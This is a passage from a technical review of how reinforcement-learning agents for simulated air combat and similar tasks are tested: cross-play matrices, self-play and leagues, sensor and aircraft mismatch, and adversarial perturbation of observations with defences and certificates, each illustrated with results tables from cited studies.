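With several candidate agents and opponents, a cross-play matrix shows whether the best agent depends on the opponent. Pope and colleagues needed such comparisons because their agent contains three separately trained policies. The "control zone" policy maneuvers to get behind the enemy and stay there. The "aggressive shooter" takes close shots that do the most damage but leave it exposed, while the "conservative shooter" values shots equally at all distances and evades more.

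None of the three policies was best against all opponents and from all starting positions. The aggressive shooter did better from head-on attacking positions, while the control zone policy did better from neutral ones. Pope and colleagues therefore trained a fourth policy, the selector, which chooses among the others ten times per second. It won at least as often against each opponent as the best single policy did.

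They then compared 13 versions of the combined agent in 100 fights against each of three opponents. The table shows wins and losses for five of the versions, whose remaining fights were draws.

| Version | Against Agent 1 | Against conservative shooter | Against aggressive shooter | Total wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58–18 | 49–42 | 50–45 | 52 |
| 7 | 54–20 | 60–29 | 67–21 | 111 |
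| 9b | 64–15 | 62–26 | 65–16 | 134 |
| 10 | 58–15 | 38–26 | 54–18 | 91 |
| 11b | 61–14 | 61–18 | 62–26 | 126 |

Pope and colleagues entered version 9b in the competition because it had the highest total. Version 11b had the best result against the conservative shooter, so a different mix of test opponents could have changed the choice. The difference between the two totals could also be due to chance, because 9b leads by only 8 and each total has a standard error of about 14 if we treat the fights as independent. The improvement from version 1 to version 9b is too large to be due to chance.

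The first cell of the table looks wrong. Version 1 beat "Agent 1", which is supposed to be the same agent, by 58 to 18, but two copies of one policy should win equally often when they play every scenario from both sides. The two may have differed in some way that Pope and colleagues do not describe. Readers can make the same check on any results table that includes matches in which an agent plays itself.

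A matrix can also show that two test opponents provide nearly the same information. The 13 versions' scores (wins minus losses) against the conservative shooter and the aggressive shooter have a correlation of 0.76. This is unsurprising, since the two shooters differ mainly in how their rewards depend on distance. Scores against Agent 1 vary about as much as chance would produce in 100 fights, so this opponent hardly helps to rank the versions.

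None of the three opponents was clearly held out from training. Pope and colleagues picked them because they resembled earlier entries from other teams, but had built all three themselves. The two shooters are also components of version 9b, and the training opponents included individual component policies and earlier versions of the agent. The agent finished second in the competition, which was a better test because the opponents came from other teams.

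### One script, self-play or a league

Developers use self-play and leagues partly to prevent the overfitting that Han and colleagues found. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026) trains pairs of aircraft for beyond-visual-range combat against a pool of opponents that grows during training.

1. The pool starts with one hand-written expert policy.
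2. Every 20 episodes, the program makes five randomly altered copies of the agent's network and tests each in ten fights.
3. If the best copy clearly outperforms the agent, the program moves the agent's network part of the way towards it.
4. If the agent then wins more than half of its fights against the expert policy, a copy of it joins the pool.
5. The agent trains mostly against opponents near a target difficulty, which rises as the agent improves. An opponent's difficulty is its win rate against the expert policy.

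Li and colleagues tested the finished agent in rounds of 1,000 fights against agents trained with four other algorithms, and report that it did better than all of them. It had not trained against these agents, but all five had learned from the same pool of opponents and may share habits that an agent trained against other opponents would not have. The result is evidence that the new algorithm learns more from this pool than the other four do, but it does not show whether training against a growing pool is better than training against a fixed opponent.

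In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained a version of their agent against opponents of fixed difficulty. Its win rate during training was high, which they attribute to overfitting to a single strategy. Han and colleagues' results make that plausible, but the training curves cannot confirm it because this version and the one it was compared with fought different opponents. An agent with easier opponents will win more often even if it has not overfitted. To settle the matter, Li and colleagues would have had to freeze both versions and test them against opponents that neither had met.

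The pool may also be less varied than its size suggests. It holds up to 50 policies, and once it is full, the program first removes those furthest in difficulty from the agent's current level. But two equally difficult opponents, each beating the expert policy 60% of the time, may use opposite tactics. In the three-tactic game, ranking the tactics by their results against one opponent would put them in a clear order, although all three are equally good on average. Removing policies by difficulty could delete the pool's only example of a tactic, and the agent may then lose its ability to beat that tactic.

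Pope and colleagues reduced this risk by giving every opponent a minimum probability of being chosen. They trained against 30 opponents as well as through self-play, and chose the more difficult ones more often. Each opponent's share stayed between 0.2% and 11.7%. Their later versions did much better than version 1, but those versions also had different rewards, component policies and starting positions, so the matrix does not show how much the training opponents contributed.

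The simulator also limits which tactics agents can learn in a league. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) uses league-based self-play in which every aircraft flies at a constant altitude and has perfect information. "Dive and Chase" cannot occur at constant altitude, so an agent trained there will not learn to exploit an opponent's avoidance of the ground or to defend itself against the tactic, however many opponents the league contains.

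The available results are consistent with the idea that training against varied opponents helps. Han and colleagues trained their agent against one script, and it lost about 30 points when a single rule was removed. Capobianco and colleagues trained theirs against 19 enemies, and it won at least 88% of its fights against three new ones. But the two games have little in common, and neither group trained a second agent with more or fewer opponents for comparison. A controlled experiment would train some agents against one script, others through self-play and others in a league, using the same simulator and amount of computation, and test them all against the same held-out opponents. It would need several training runs per method, since Han and colleagues' ten runs differed by up to 10 points with identical settings.

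Even a large league prepares an agent only for the kinds of variation it contains. The 19 machines had different weapons and attacks, but the agent always fought them one at a time, and it lost heavily against pairs. A league of 50 opponents fought one at a time could leave the same weakness, so training would need to vary the number of enemies as well as their tactics.

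## Tests with changed sensors, aircraft and threat data

A tester can also keep the opponent fixed and replace the sensor model $O$ or the model of aircraft and weapons $P$. These models are easier to change in measured steps than tactics are. For example, the tester can gradually raise a radar's noise or shorten its range to find where the frozen policy starts to fail.

### How sensor errors reach the policy

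Let $x_t$ be the true value of a quantity at step $t$, such as the distance to the enemy. The table shows what the policy receives under each kind of mismatch.

| Mismatch | What the policy receives |
|---|---|
| Random error | $x_t + e_t$, with a new error $e_t$ at each step |
| Bias | $x_t + b$, where $b$ is constant or changes slowly |
| Delay | $x_{t-d}$, the value from $d$ steps ago |
| Lower update rate | the last reading, repeated until a new one arrives |
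| Lost detection | no reading, or a placeholder such as zero |
| False track | an entry for an object that does not exist |
| Shorter detection range | no entry for the enemy until it is closer |
| Jamming | a mixture of large errors, lost detections and false tracks |
| Outdated intelligence | a position that was correct before the fight and stays wrong throughout it |

*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) lists several real causes of such errors. A radar warning receiver, which alerts the pilot to enemy radars, can report threats that do not exist. An infrared sensor can lose an aircraft against a sky with little contrast. Without GPS, an aircraft may have to rely on inertial navigation, which estimates position from the aircraft's measured motion and can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At 0.8 nautical miles an hour, the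 error is about 740 m after half an hour.

Errors of similar size can have different effects. A random error of 100 m scatters the readings on both sides of the true distance. But if two aircraft approach each other at 600 m/s, a half-second delay makes the enemy appear 300 m too far away in every reading, so a policy that fires at a certain distance would fire late.

The effect of a lost detection depends on what values the software substitutes for the missing data. Sun and Tan's simulator, BVR Sim, fills the entries for absent objects with zeros and includes an indicator of whether an entry is valid. If the radar never lost the enemy during training, nothing would have taught the policy what the indicator means, and it may react to the zeros as if they were real measurements.

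The length of gaps in sensor data matters as well as their number. *Learning to Fly* (2026), a study of camera-guided drones outside combat, removes each visual reading with a probability of 0.2, but only in testing, with the policies frozen. If the losses are independent, the average gap lasts 1.25 steps, and only one gap in 625 lasts five steps or more. A fighter that turns its radar away may lose contact with the enemy for many seconds. A policy could pass this drone test but fail if the same share of readings were lost in one long gap.

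### Memory and noisy air combat

A policy that uses only the current observation cannot tell whether a sudden jump in the enemy's position is real or a sensor error. A policy with memory can compare the reading with earlier ones, average out some of the random error, estimate the enemy's velocity to correct for a delay, and keep track of an enemy that has disappeared from the radar. Memory is less useful against a constant bias, because the readings are all consistent with each other. The policy can detect the bias only if another sensor, or the outcome of its own manoeuvres, contradicts them.

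Developers can give an agent memory by feeding its network the last few observations together ("stacking") or by using a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. They can also put a separate filter in front of the policy. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with each new measurement, to keep estimating the target's distance when the sensor loses it.

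In *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat*, Tasbas, Sahin and Ure (2023) measured the benefit of stacking in a simple two-dimensional dogfight. The aircraft fly at 4 to 8 m/s in fights of at most 200 steps. At each step, the agent earns up to 1 point for staying behind the enemy, within 100 m and pointing towards it. Tasbas and colleagues added random errors to the enemy's position and heading, then calculated the distance and angles from these noisy values to keep each observation consistent. The table gives the highest score at each noise level.

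| Position noise | 1 observation | 2 stacked | 4 stacked | 8 stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.3 | 105.1 | 106.9 | 104.6 |
| 3 | 102.8 | 102.1 | 101.6 | 102.8 |
| 5 | 90.8 | 96.1 | 97.7 | 98.3 |
| 10 | 68.2 | 80.9 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 70.5 |
| 40 | 19.1 | 34.4 | 40.0 | 45.5 |

Stacking makes no clear difference at the two lowest noise levels, but at higher levels, stacking eight observations roughly offsets a doubling of the noise. For example, the agent scores 70.5 with eight observations at noise 20 and 68.2 with one at noise 10. Averaging the readings alone could not achieve this, because the enemy flies 28 to 56 m between the first and last of eight readings, so the network must also learn how the enemy moves.

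Tasbas and colleagues describe the noise figures as variances in some places and as standard deviations in others, so the size of these errors in metres is unclear. A figure of 20 could mean a typical error of 20 m or of 4.5 m. At a distance of 50 m, a sideways error of 20 m changes the enemy's apparent direction by 22°, compared with 5° for an error of 4.5 m.

Each agent in this experiment trained and fought at the same noise level, so the experiment is not a swap test. The fall from 107.3 to 19.1 measures how much harder combat becomes for an agent that has trained for the noise. To measure mismatch, Tasbas and colleagues would have had to test the agent trained at noise 1 at noise 20, without further training.

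The same limitation applies to their test of self-play. At noise 10, they trained each agent against a copy of itself, updated every 50,000 steps, and then ran 1,000 fights against an agent trained without self-play. The self-play agent won 726 fights and lost 99. When the training copy had acted randomly 90% of the time, the agent won 574 and lost 309. Better training opponents helped, but both sides had trained at this noise level, so the result is not evidence that self-play protects an agent from unfamiliar noise.

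Memory can also help for reasons unrelated to sensor errors. In *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026), a recurrent flight controller clearly outperformed one without memory even when the sensor had no distortion and the target did not evade. The paper's explanation is that a recurrent network can add up past errors and so correct a persistent one, which matters when an interceptor flies through very different conditions.

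### Noise that appears only in testing

Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, tested a true sensor swap, but with a ground robot and no enemy. The robot drives to a goal in a simulated 10 × 10 m maze, using 20 distance readings from a lidar (a laser range finder). Inside a randomly placed square zone, the simulator adds strong random errors to these readings. The researchers trained policies with two algorithms, PPO and TD3, then tested each policy without further training in five sets of 100 runs.

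| Algorithm | Training | Success without noise | Success with 7 × 7 m noise zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | no noise | 83.0% | 35.2% |
| PPO | 3 × 3 m noise zone | 68.0% | 54.0% |
| TD3 | no noise | 87.2% | 51.4% |
| TD3 | 3 × 3 m noise zone | 69.6% | below 51.4% |

PPO trained without noise loses 47.8 percentage points in the large zone. PPO trained with some noise reaches 54.0% there, so at least 18.8 points of this loss are due to the mismatch between training and test conditions. However, PPO trained with noise scores 15 points lower when the sensor works properly. The benefit also depends on the learning algorithm, because noisy training makes TD3 worse at every noise level.

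Training with noise also changed how the policies failed, which success rates alone don't show. In 100 traced runs with the large zone, PPO trained without noise reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time 50 times. PPO trained with noise reached the goal 49 times and crashed 51 times. The reward explains this riskier behaviour, because it penalised running out of time as much as crashing, so the robot had nothing to lose by driving blind. An aircraft that breaks off an attack when its radar fails is usually better off than one that crashes, so a combat test should count the two outcomes separately.

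The policies had even more trouble when a sensor failed completely. Wisniewski and colleagues gave the robot a camera instead of a lidar, removed the obstacles, and blacked out the image whenever the robot was within a 3 × 3 m zone around the goal. PPO trained with a working camera succeeded in all 100 runs without the blackout but only 5 with it, because the robot usually stopped when the image went black. After training with blackouts, it succeeded 75 times by driving in circles until it found the goal, which would be a poor strategy around obstacles.

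Adding memory did not solve this problem. Memory can let a network bridge gaps in its observations, but the network still has to learn how during training. In the normal maze with a working camera, a recurrent version of PPO scored 82.2%, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary version. But when both were trained and tested with 3 × 3 m blackout zones, the recurrent version scored 58.6% and the ordinary version 69.2%.

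Training with one kind of sensor error may not prepare a policy for another. *ARMOR* (2025) reports results for drone controllers trained with errors in one sensor and tested with errors in a different one. Its own controller, trained only with rapidly oscillating gyroscope errors, succeeded in 70% of tests with slowly drifting GPS errors, and in 55% when the accelerometer was wrong as well. A controller that used an older method and had trained only with GPS errors crashed in 75% of tests with gyroscope and accelerometer errors. Errors that an enemy computes to do the most harm to a given policy are a harder test still.

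### Late warnings, faster missiles and outdated maps

In air combat, a shorter detection range mainly leaves less time to react. In *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*, Niu, Zhou and Xiong (2025) trained an F-16 agent that switches between three evasion policies according to the missile's distance and direction. Its success rate rose to 85.06% when it detected the missile more than 8 km away. Late detection makes evasion harder for any agent, so measuring the effect of a mismatch between training and test conditions would require a second policy trained for late warnings.

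Many researchers cannot run that test because their simulators have no radar model. BVR Sim has one, and Sun and Tan give an example of how much one change to the threat model can matter. They launched the same missile from 30 km at an aircraft flying straight ahead and changed only the missile's guidance. The missile hit after 36 seconds at Mach 1.35 with proportional navigation, a standard method that steers according to how fast the direction to the target changes, and after 28 seconds at Mach 1.71 with a method that first climbs to save energy.

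An agent that decides every 0.4 seconds would make 70 decisions before impact instead of 90. If it had learned to begin its evasive turn a fixed time after launch, it might turn too late. Sun and Tan did not test an evading policy against the two missiles, and they call the result a qualitative check because they could not recover the original flight records.

Search tested the effect of outdated intelligence in Tunnel, a small open simulator built around an F-16 flight model. The aircraft has to reach a safe area without entering the range of enemy missiles. It has no GPS, but carries a short-range laser range finder and a forward-facing camera. The program starts with an outdated list of enemy positions, plots the most efficient route around them, and passes the route to an autopilot.

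With a correct list, the aircraft reached the goal reliably. With the outdated one, it sometimes flew into missile zones that its sensors had not found, and Search calls its success "marginal" without giving a figure. The planner and the autopilot were conventional programs, so nothing the agent had learned caused this failure. Any agent that trusts a wrong list can make the same mistake.

A learned policy could also ignore its camera. If the list is always correct in training, the policy can earn its full reward by following the list alone, and it may keep doing so even after the camera shows a missile site that is not on it. A tester could check for this by putting an unlisted site in plain view of the camera. If the policy does not change course, a better camera will not help.

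### One policy in five aircraft

Sun and Tan's experiment with different aircraft directly tests a changed $P$. They trained one policy in the F-16 and another in all five aircraft, froze both, and flew each in every aircraft against a fixed rule-based opponent. Each policy outputs desired changes in heading, altitude and speed, and a conventional controller moves the control surfaces and throttle to achieve them. The table gives win rates in per cent, nominally over 960 fights each, with the controller settings either for the aircraft being flown ("own") or for the F-16.

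| Agent | Controller | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 policy | own | 52.81 | 47.40 | 22.00 | 80.11 | 32.47 |
| F-16 policy | F-16 | 53.13 | 24.90 | 1.88 | 0.00 | 26.04 |
| All-aircraft policy | own | 65.85 | 52.92 | 33.54 | 77.08 | 47.08 |
| All-aircraft policy | F-16 | 65.63 | 35.71 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 44.68 |
| Scripted rule | – | 31.88 | 3.82 | 11.41 | 44.31 | 8.75 |

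When flying the F-22, the F-16 policy wins 80.11% of its fights with the F-22 controller and none with the F-16 controller. The network is identical in both cases, so the failure comes from how the controller turns the policy's commands into aircraft movements. A command for a 45° turn has the same effect in every aircraft only if the controller can deliver that turn. Results for the all-aircraft policy confirm this, since it had trained in the F-22 and still won only 0.34% of its fights with the wrong controller.

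A tester can detect this fault before running any fights by commanding standard turns, climbs and speed changes and checking whether the aircraft performs them. The size of the fault's effect is hard to predict. In the F-4N, the all-aircraft policy lost only 2.4 points with the F-16 controller, a drop that could be due to chance.

The 80.11% win rate in the F-22 is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The F-22 is an easier aircraft to win with, since even the scripted rule does better in it than in the F-16. In the F/A-18, the same policy won only 22.00%, compared with 33.54% for the all-aircraft policy. The policy also benefited from a controller that engineers had tuned for each aircraft. Because BVR Sim can select radar settings by aircraft type, changing the aircraft may have changed the sensors too.

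Sun and Tan caution that they could recover only aggregate results from an older experiment, and that these support a claim about the controllers but not a comparison of learning methods. Without records of individual fights, nobody can check whether the F-22 crashed or the enemy shot it down. Some of the percentages are impossible for exactly 960 fights. Three wins would be 0.31% and four would be 0.42%, so the 0.34% must come from a different number of fights or some kind of averaging. These problems matter for the smaller differences but don't cast doubt on one as large as 80 points.

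### What varied training bought

With matching controllers, the all-aircraft policy won 55.29% of its fights on average, compared with 46.96% for the F-16 policy. One of its largest advantages, 13 points, was in the F-16, the only aircraft the other policy had trained in. Its average advantage in the other four aircraft was 7 points. Varied training therefore seems to have produced a stronger policy in general, although the F-16 policy may instead have come from a poor training run. The table does not measure how the all-aircraft policy would perform in an unfamiliar aircraft, because it had trained in all five.

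A study of aerial firefighting, which has no enemy, offers better-controlled comparisons. In *Brittle by Design?*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) trained PPO policies to assign tactics to ten simulated aircraft every ten minutes. The score is close to 1 if the aircraft contain the fire with little damage, and usually negative if the fire escapes the region. At each location, they tested every frozen policy on the same 1,000 fires.

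In one experiment, a policy trained on fires that always started at the same point in the Pyrenees scored 0.927 on fires from that point, but −0.069 when the starting point varied within a region of 4 km². A policy trained on varied starting points scored only 0.017 on the same varied fires. With the second policy as the reference, 0.910 of the 0.996-point fall is due to the greater difficulty of the varied fires, and 0.086 is due to the mismatch between training and test conditions.

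The mismatch is still substantial, because no policy had much to gain on these fires. Compared with random tactics, which scored −0.122, training on varied fires gained 0.139 and training on a single starting point gained 0.053, less than half as much.

Çetinkaya and colleagues also trained policies on an easy location (Palisades, in California), on the difficult one in the Pyrenees, and on both. The three training sets had the same total number of fires. The table includes a third location, the Greek island of Salamis, which was in none of the training sets.

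| Policy | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The policy trained on both locations matched each specialist at its own location and did best on Salamis. The policy trained only on Palisades, the easy location, did worse than random tactics on Salamis. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that most tactics work in Palisades, so the policy had little reason to learn good ones. It may also have failed partly because the observation includes a code for the location, and a policy trained at one location never learns to respond to the codes for the others.

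The order of training also mattered. A policy trained first on Palisades and then on the Pyrenees, with half of its fires at each, averaged 0.467 over the two locations, compared with 0.495 for the policy trained on both at once. The policy trained in sequence may have partly forgotten Palisades.

Changing the weather mostly made the task harder for every method. In hotter, drier and windier conditions in Palisades, the policy trained on both locations scored 0.380, down from 0.973, but its lead over the better of the two untrained methods grew from 0.113 to 0.232.

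Agents trained under the test conditions do not always score highest. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) compared agents on 60 variations of the Atari games Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. They added noise to the transition probabilities $P$, which govern what happens after each move, but the agents still observed the game correctly. In several cases, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy games than agents trained with it. Similarly, Pac-Man agents trained against randomly moving ghosts scored higher against ghosts that could teleport than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

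Bono and colleagues found that the effect tended to occur when both agents had explored similar situations during training. When the noisy game led to situations that never came up in the clean one, training with noise was better. However, the correlation between their two measures, at least as they define them, has the opposite sign from what this explanation predicts, so the explanation needs checking. Most of their agents also stored a separate value for every situation and action, which is impossible in a realistic air-combat simulator.

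Even so, Wisniewski and colleagues' TD3 robot shows a similar pattern with a neural network and noisy sensors. A plausible reason is that noise makes the basic task harder to learn, which can outweigh the benefit of having trained with it. Developers who add noise or jamming to training should therefore also train an agent without it and test both under the degraded conditions. Otherwise they may end up with a policy that the varied training has made weaker in all conditions.

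## Tests with deliberately corrupted inputs

Random sensor errors are rarely the ones that would hurt a policy most, but an enemy who can interfere with an agent's observations may be able to choose the most harmful ones. Some researchers therefore test a frozen policy with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to its observations computed to make it act badly.

### The state-adversarial decision process

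Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this test as a state-adversarial Markov decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*.

1. The adversary sees the true state $s$ and picks a false one, $\nu(s)$, from a permitted set $B(s)$.
2. The policy receives the false state and picks an action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$.
3. The environment moves on from the true state $s$.

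In their experiments, the permitted set contains every observation in which each number is within $\varepsilon$, the perturbation size, of its true value. Without some limit, the adversary could hide everything, making the problem trivial.

In the duel, this adversary would replace the sensor model $O$ and leave $P$ and $\mu$ unchanged. It chooses errors based on the policy it is attacking, whereas a noisy radar's errors don't depend on the policy. An enemy pilot can also change what the agent observes by manoeuvring, but *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) treats that as a separate problem because manoeuvring also changes the true situation.

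### How a gradient finds a harmful change

A tester with a copy of the network can calculate the gradient, a list of how strongly each input affects the network's output. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient in four steps.

1. Record the action that the policy prefers for the true observation $o$.
2. Define a loss $L$ that rises as the policy's preference for that action weakens.
3. Calculate the gradient of $L$ with respect to every input.
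4. Raise an input by $\varepsilon$ if this increases the loss, and lower it by $\varepsilon$ otherwise.

The new observation is

$$o' = o + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_o L).$$

The method works because many tiny changes all push the output in the same direction. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with every weight of size $w$. The computed change shifts the output by $n\varepsilon w$. If each input instead moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon w$. For an image of 256 × 256 pixels, $n$ is 65,536, so the computed change shifts the output 256 times as far as a typical random one.

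Testers need to compare each attack with random noise of equal size. If the noise lowers the agent's performance as much as the attack does, the policy is fragile even without an attacker. If only the attack lowers performance, the weakness matters mainly where someone can exploit it.

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on simulated walking robots trained with PPO. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes. The first attack uses reward predictions left over from training, and the second looks for the largest change in the robot's action. The strongest attack in each row uses new predictions, which the attacker learns by watching the frozen policy.

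| Robot | No change | Random noise | Old predictions | Largest action change | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 734 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 884 |

Random noise reduces the hopper's reward by 8%, while the strongest attack reduces it by 77%. The walker's reward falls by less than 4% under random noise and under each of the first two attacks, but by 80% under the strongest. Testing with only the first two attacks would have made the walker look robust. A policy that withstands one attack may still fail against another that is better at finding harmful perturbations.

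### A command agent in StarCraft II

Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) tried such an attack on a military task in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*. The group, from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, trained agents to command a Blue force in the strategy game StarCraft II, with the speed, range and damage of its units adjusted to resemble real equipment. In the TigerClaw scenario, which Army experts developed, Blue attacks across a dry riverbed that has only two crossing points. In the National Training Center scenario, Blue defends Fort Irwin. Red follows a fixed script in both.

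The agent receives a 256 × 256 image of the map and 287 other numbers, such as the type and health of units. It orders each group of units, such as tanks or aviation, either to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine regions of the map. Its score rises by 10 points for each Red unit destroyed and falls by 10 for each Blue unit lost. In TigerClaw, the score also rises by 10 for each unit that crosses the riverbed and falls by 10 for each that retreats.

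Dabholkar and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, PPO and A3C, and then froze them. They perturbed the agents' inputs with the fast gradient sign method and ran 100 fights at each perturbation size. In most of the four combinations of scenario and algorithm, the median reward fell steeply at sizes of only 0.05 and 0.08. Results at these sizes varied widely from fight to fight, so small perturbations were not a reliable attack. Larger ones were more reliable but easier for a person looking at the map to notice.

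The attack worked mainly by misdirecting Blue's troops. In TigerClaw, the PPO agent sent units to regions without Red troops, and some units moved back and forth around one spot. At a perturbation size of 0.1, Blue's aviation, which is critical to winning this scenario, finished with 2% of its health, while Red's finished with 77%. At Fort Irwin, Blue retreated to the bottom of the map instead of pursuing Red. Blue's casualties were only slightly higher than without the attack, so counting them alone would miss most of the attack's effect. Red kept far more of its health because the two forces hardly met.

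The agents were most vulnerable to changes in the map image. In three of the four combinations, small changes to the image alone lowered the mean reward about as much as changes to all inputs, while small changes to the 287 numbers had little effect. The image has 228 times as many inputs, so the gradient method has more values to change, and the image also shows where the troops are.

Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that their results raise serious questions about using such agents where observations contain "noise either benign or malicious". Their evidence supports this only for malicious noise, because they do not report rewards under random noise of equal size. Zhang and colleagues' hopper shows that the two kinds of noise can have very different effects.

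### Weak agents that hardly react

In TigerClaw, even perturbations larger than 0.1 reduced the A3C agent's reward much less than in the other cases. However, this agent also earned a far lower reward than the PPO agent without an attack. To find out whether the algorithm or the weak training was responsible, Dabholkar and colleagues trained another PPO agent for only 1 million steps instead of about 40 million, so that its reward matched A3C's. It responded to the attack in much the same way as the A3C agent, which suggests that weak training was responsible.

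They then applied 10,000 random perturbations to a single observation. The fully trained PPO agent's predictions changed, but those of both weak agents hardly did, because the weak agents give nearly the same orders whatever the map shows.

Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example with three states and two actions, where only one action earns a reward in each state. The best policy collects a total reward of 100. An adversary that can replace any observed state with any other makes this policy choose the wrong action every time, reducing its total to 0. A policy that chooses at random collects 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores its observations.

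The random policy beats the best one only when an adversary fully controls the observations. Dabholkar and colleagues compare their two algorithms partly by the share of reward that each agent keeps under attack. This measure favours weak agents, as the robustness gap does.

### What a real attacker could change

The attacker in the StarCraft II study knew the network's weights, intercepted every observation, and could alter each of 65,536 pixels separately. Dabholkar and colleagues suggest that a cyberattack on battlefield sensors could achieve this. A jammer or decoy could not shift thousands of pixels by tiny amounts in a pattern calculated from the network's weights. A jammer disturbs the signal that reaches a radar, and the radar's own processing then determines what appears on the map, while a decoy adds one object in one place. An attacker who had taken over the data link could make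 such changes, but could also simply delete Red's tanks from the map.

The more serious part of this objection is that attackers would need control over individual pixels, which is much harder to get than knowledge of the weights. They may not need the weights, since Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers computed perturbations on one network and used them successfully against another.

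Even if no enemy could carry out the attack, it measures how sensitive the policy is to its inputs. Zhang and colleagues use their adversary partly to represent the worst case of ordinary measurement error. If a policy withstands the strongest known attack of a given size, random errors of that size are unlikely to defeat it. Developers can also use the test to find a weak component, such as the map image in StarCraft II.

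An agent that fails a test will not necessarily lose in battle, because the harmful pattern may never occur outside the computer. Passing a test that allows only small changes to each pixel also doesn't show that the agent can handle decoys, which change a few pixels by a large amount.

A more realistic test restricts the adversary to errors that real equipment could cause. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) simulates the spoofing of satellite navigation, in which false signals make a drone miscalculate its position. The drone has to reach a destination among moving obstacles. In the simpler attack, its calculated position is wrong by the same amount throughout the flight. In the other, the spoofer shifts the drone's apparent position away from the nearest obstacle, so the obstacle seems farther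 away than it is.

The second attack can shift the position by at most 8 m and has to build up the error gradually, because a sudden jump would trigger the receiver's checks. Neither attack requires knowledge of the network. A similar test for air combat could let the adversary choose when and from which direction to jam and where to place a few decoys, then search for the combination that harms the policy most.

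### Training against perturbations

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the agent learns while an attacker perturbs its observations. Zhang and colleagues found that the simple version of this often ruins the agent's performance. They proposed instead a training penalty essentially equal to the largest change in the agent's action that any permitted perturbation could cause. The table shows the more robust of their two versions of this penalty.

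| Robot | Training | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ordinary | 3,168 | 734 |
| Hopper | attacks in half of the steps | 174 | 42 |
| Hopper | attacks in every step | 6 | 4 |
| Hopper | penalty | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Humanoid | ordinary | 5,271 | 884 |
| Humanoid | attacks in half of the steps | 234 | 98 |
| Humanoid | attacks in every step | 141 | 113 |
| Humanoid | penalty | 6,624 | 6,074 |

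The hopper trained under constant attack keeps 59% of its reward when attacked, compared with 23% for one trained normally, but it barely learned to hop. The penalty improves the reward under attack without reducing the normal reward, but the strongest attack still removes 60% of the hopper's reward.

The penalty rests on a theorem similar to the step-by-step limit for changed sensors. The adversary can reduce the expected total reward by at most

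$$\alpha \cdot \max_{s}\,\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, in absolute value, for one step. A policy whose actions barely change under perturbation therefore cannot lose much. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, while the total reward can never exceed 100. The theorem then says nothing useful unless the distance is below about 0.005, so it justifies the penalty without guaranteeing a particular result.

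Zhang and colleagues tested their agents against five attacks. The penalty was not designed around any one of them, but all five made small changes to every input, the kind of change the penalty covers, so the experiment does not show how the agents would cope with a lost track or a decoy.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the permitted set can change a decision, or that the harm from any such perturbation is limited. It covers even attacks nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the set. Software produces a certificate by passing the whole range of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer, to get guaranteed upper and lower limits on the output. These limits are usually wider than the exact ones, which take too long to compute while a robot is moving.

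Zhang and colleagues calculated certificates for Atari games in which an attacker could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. Such an attack cut an ordinary agent's score in Pong from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. For agents trained with the penalty, they proved that no attack of this size would change any action in Pong or Freeway. They proved the same for 98.4% of actions in BankHeist, but only 47.5% in RoadRunner. The RoadRunner agent still lost no reward when they attacked it, so an action without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable.

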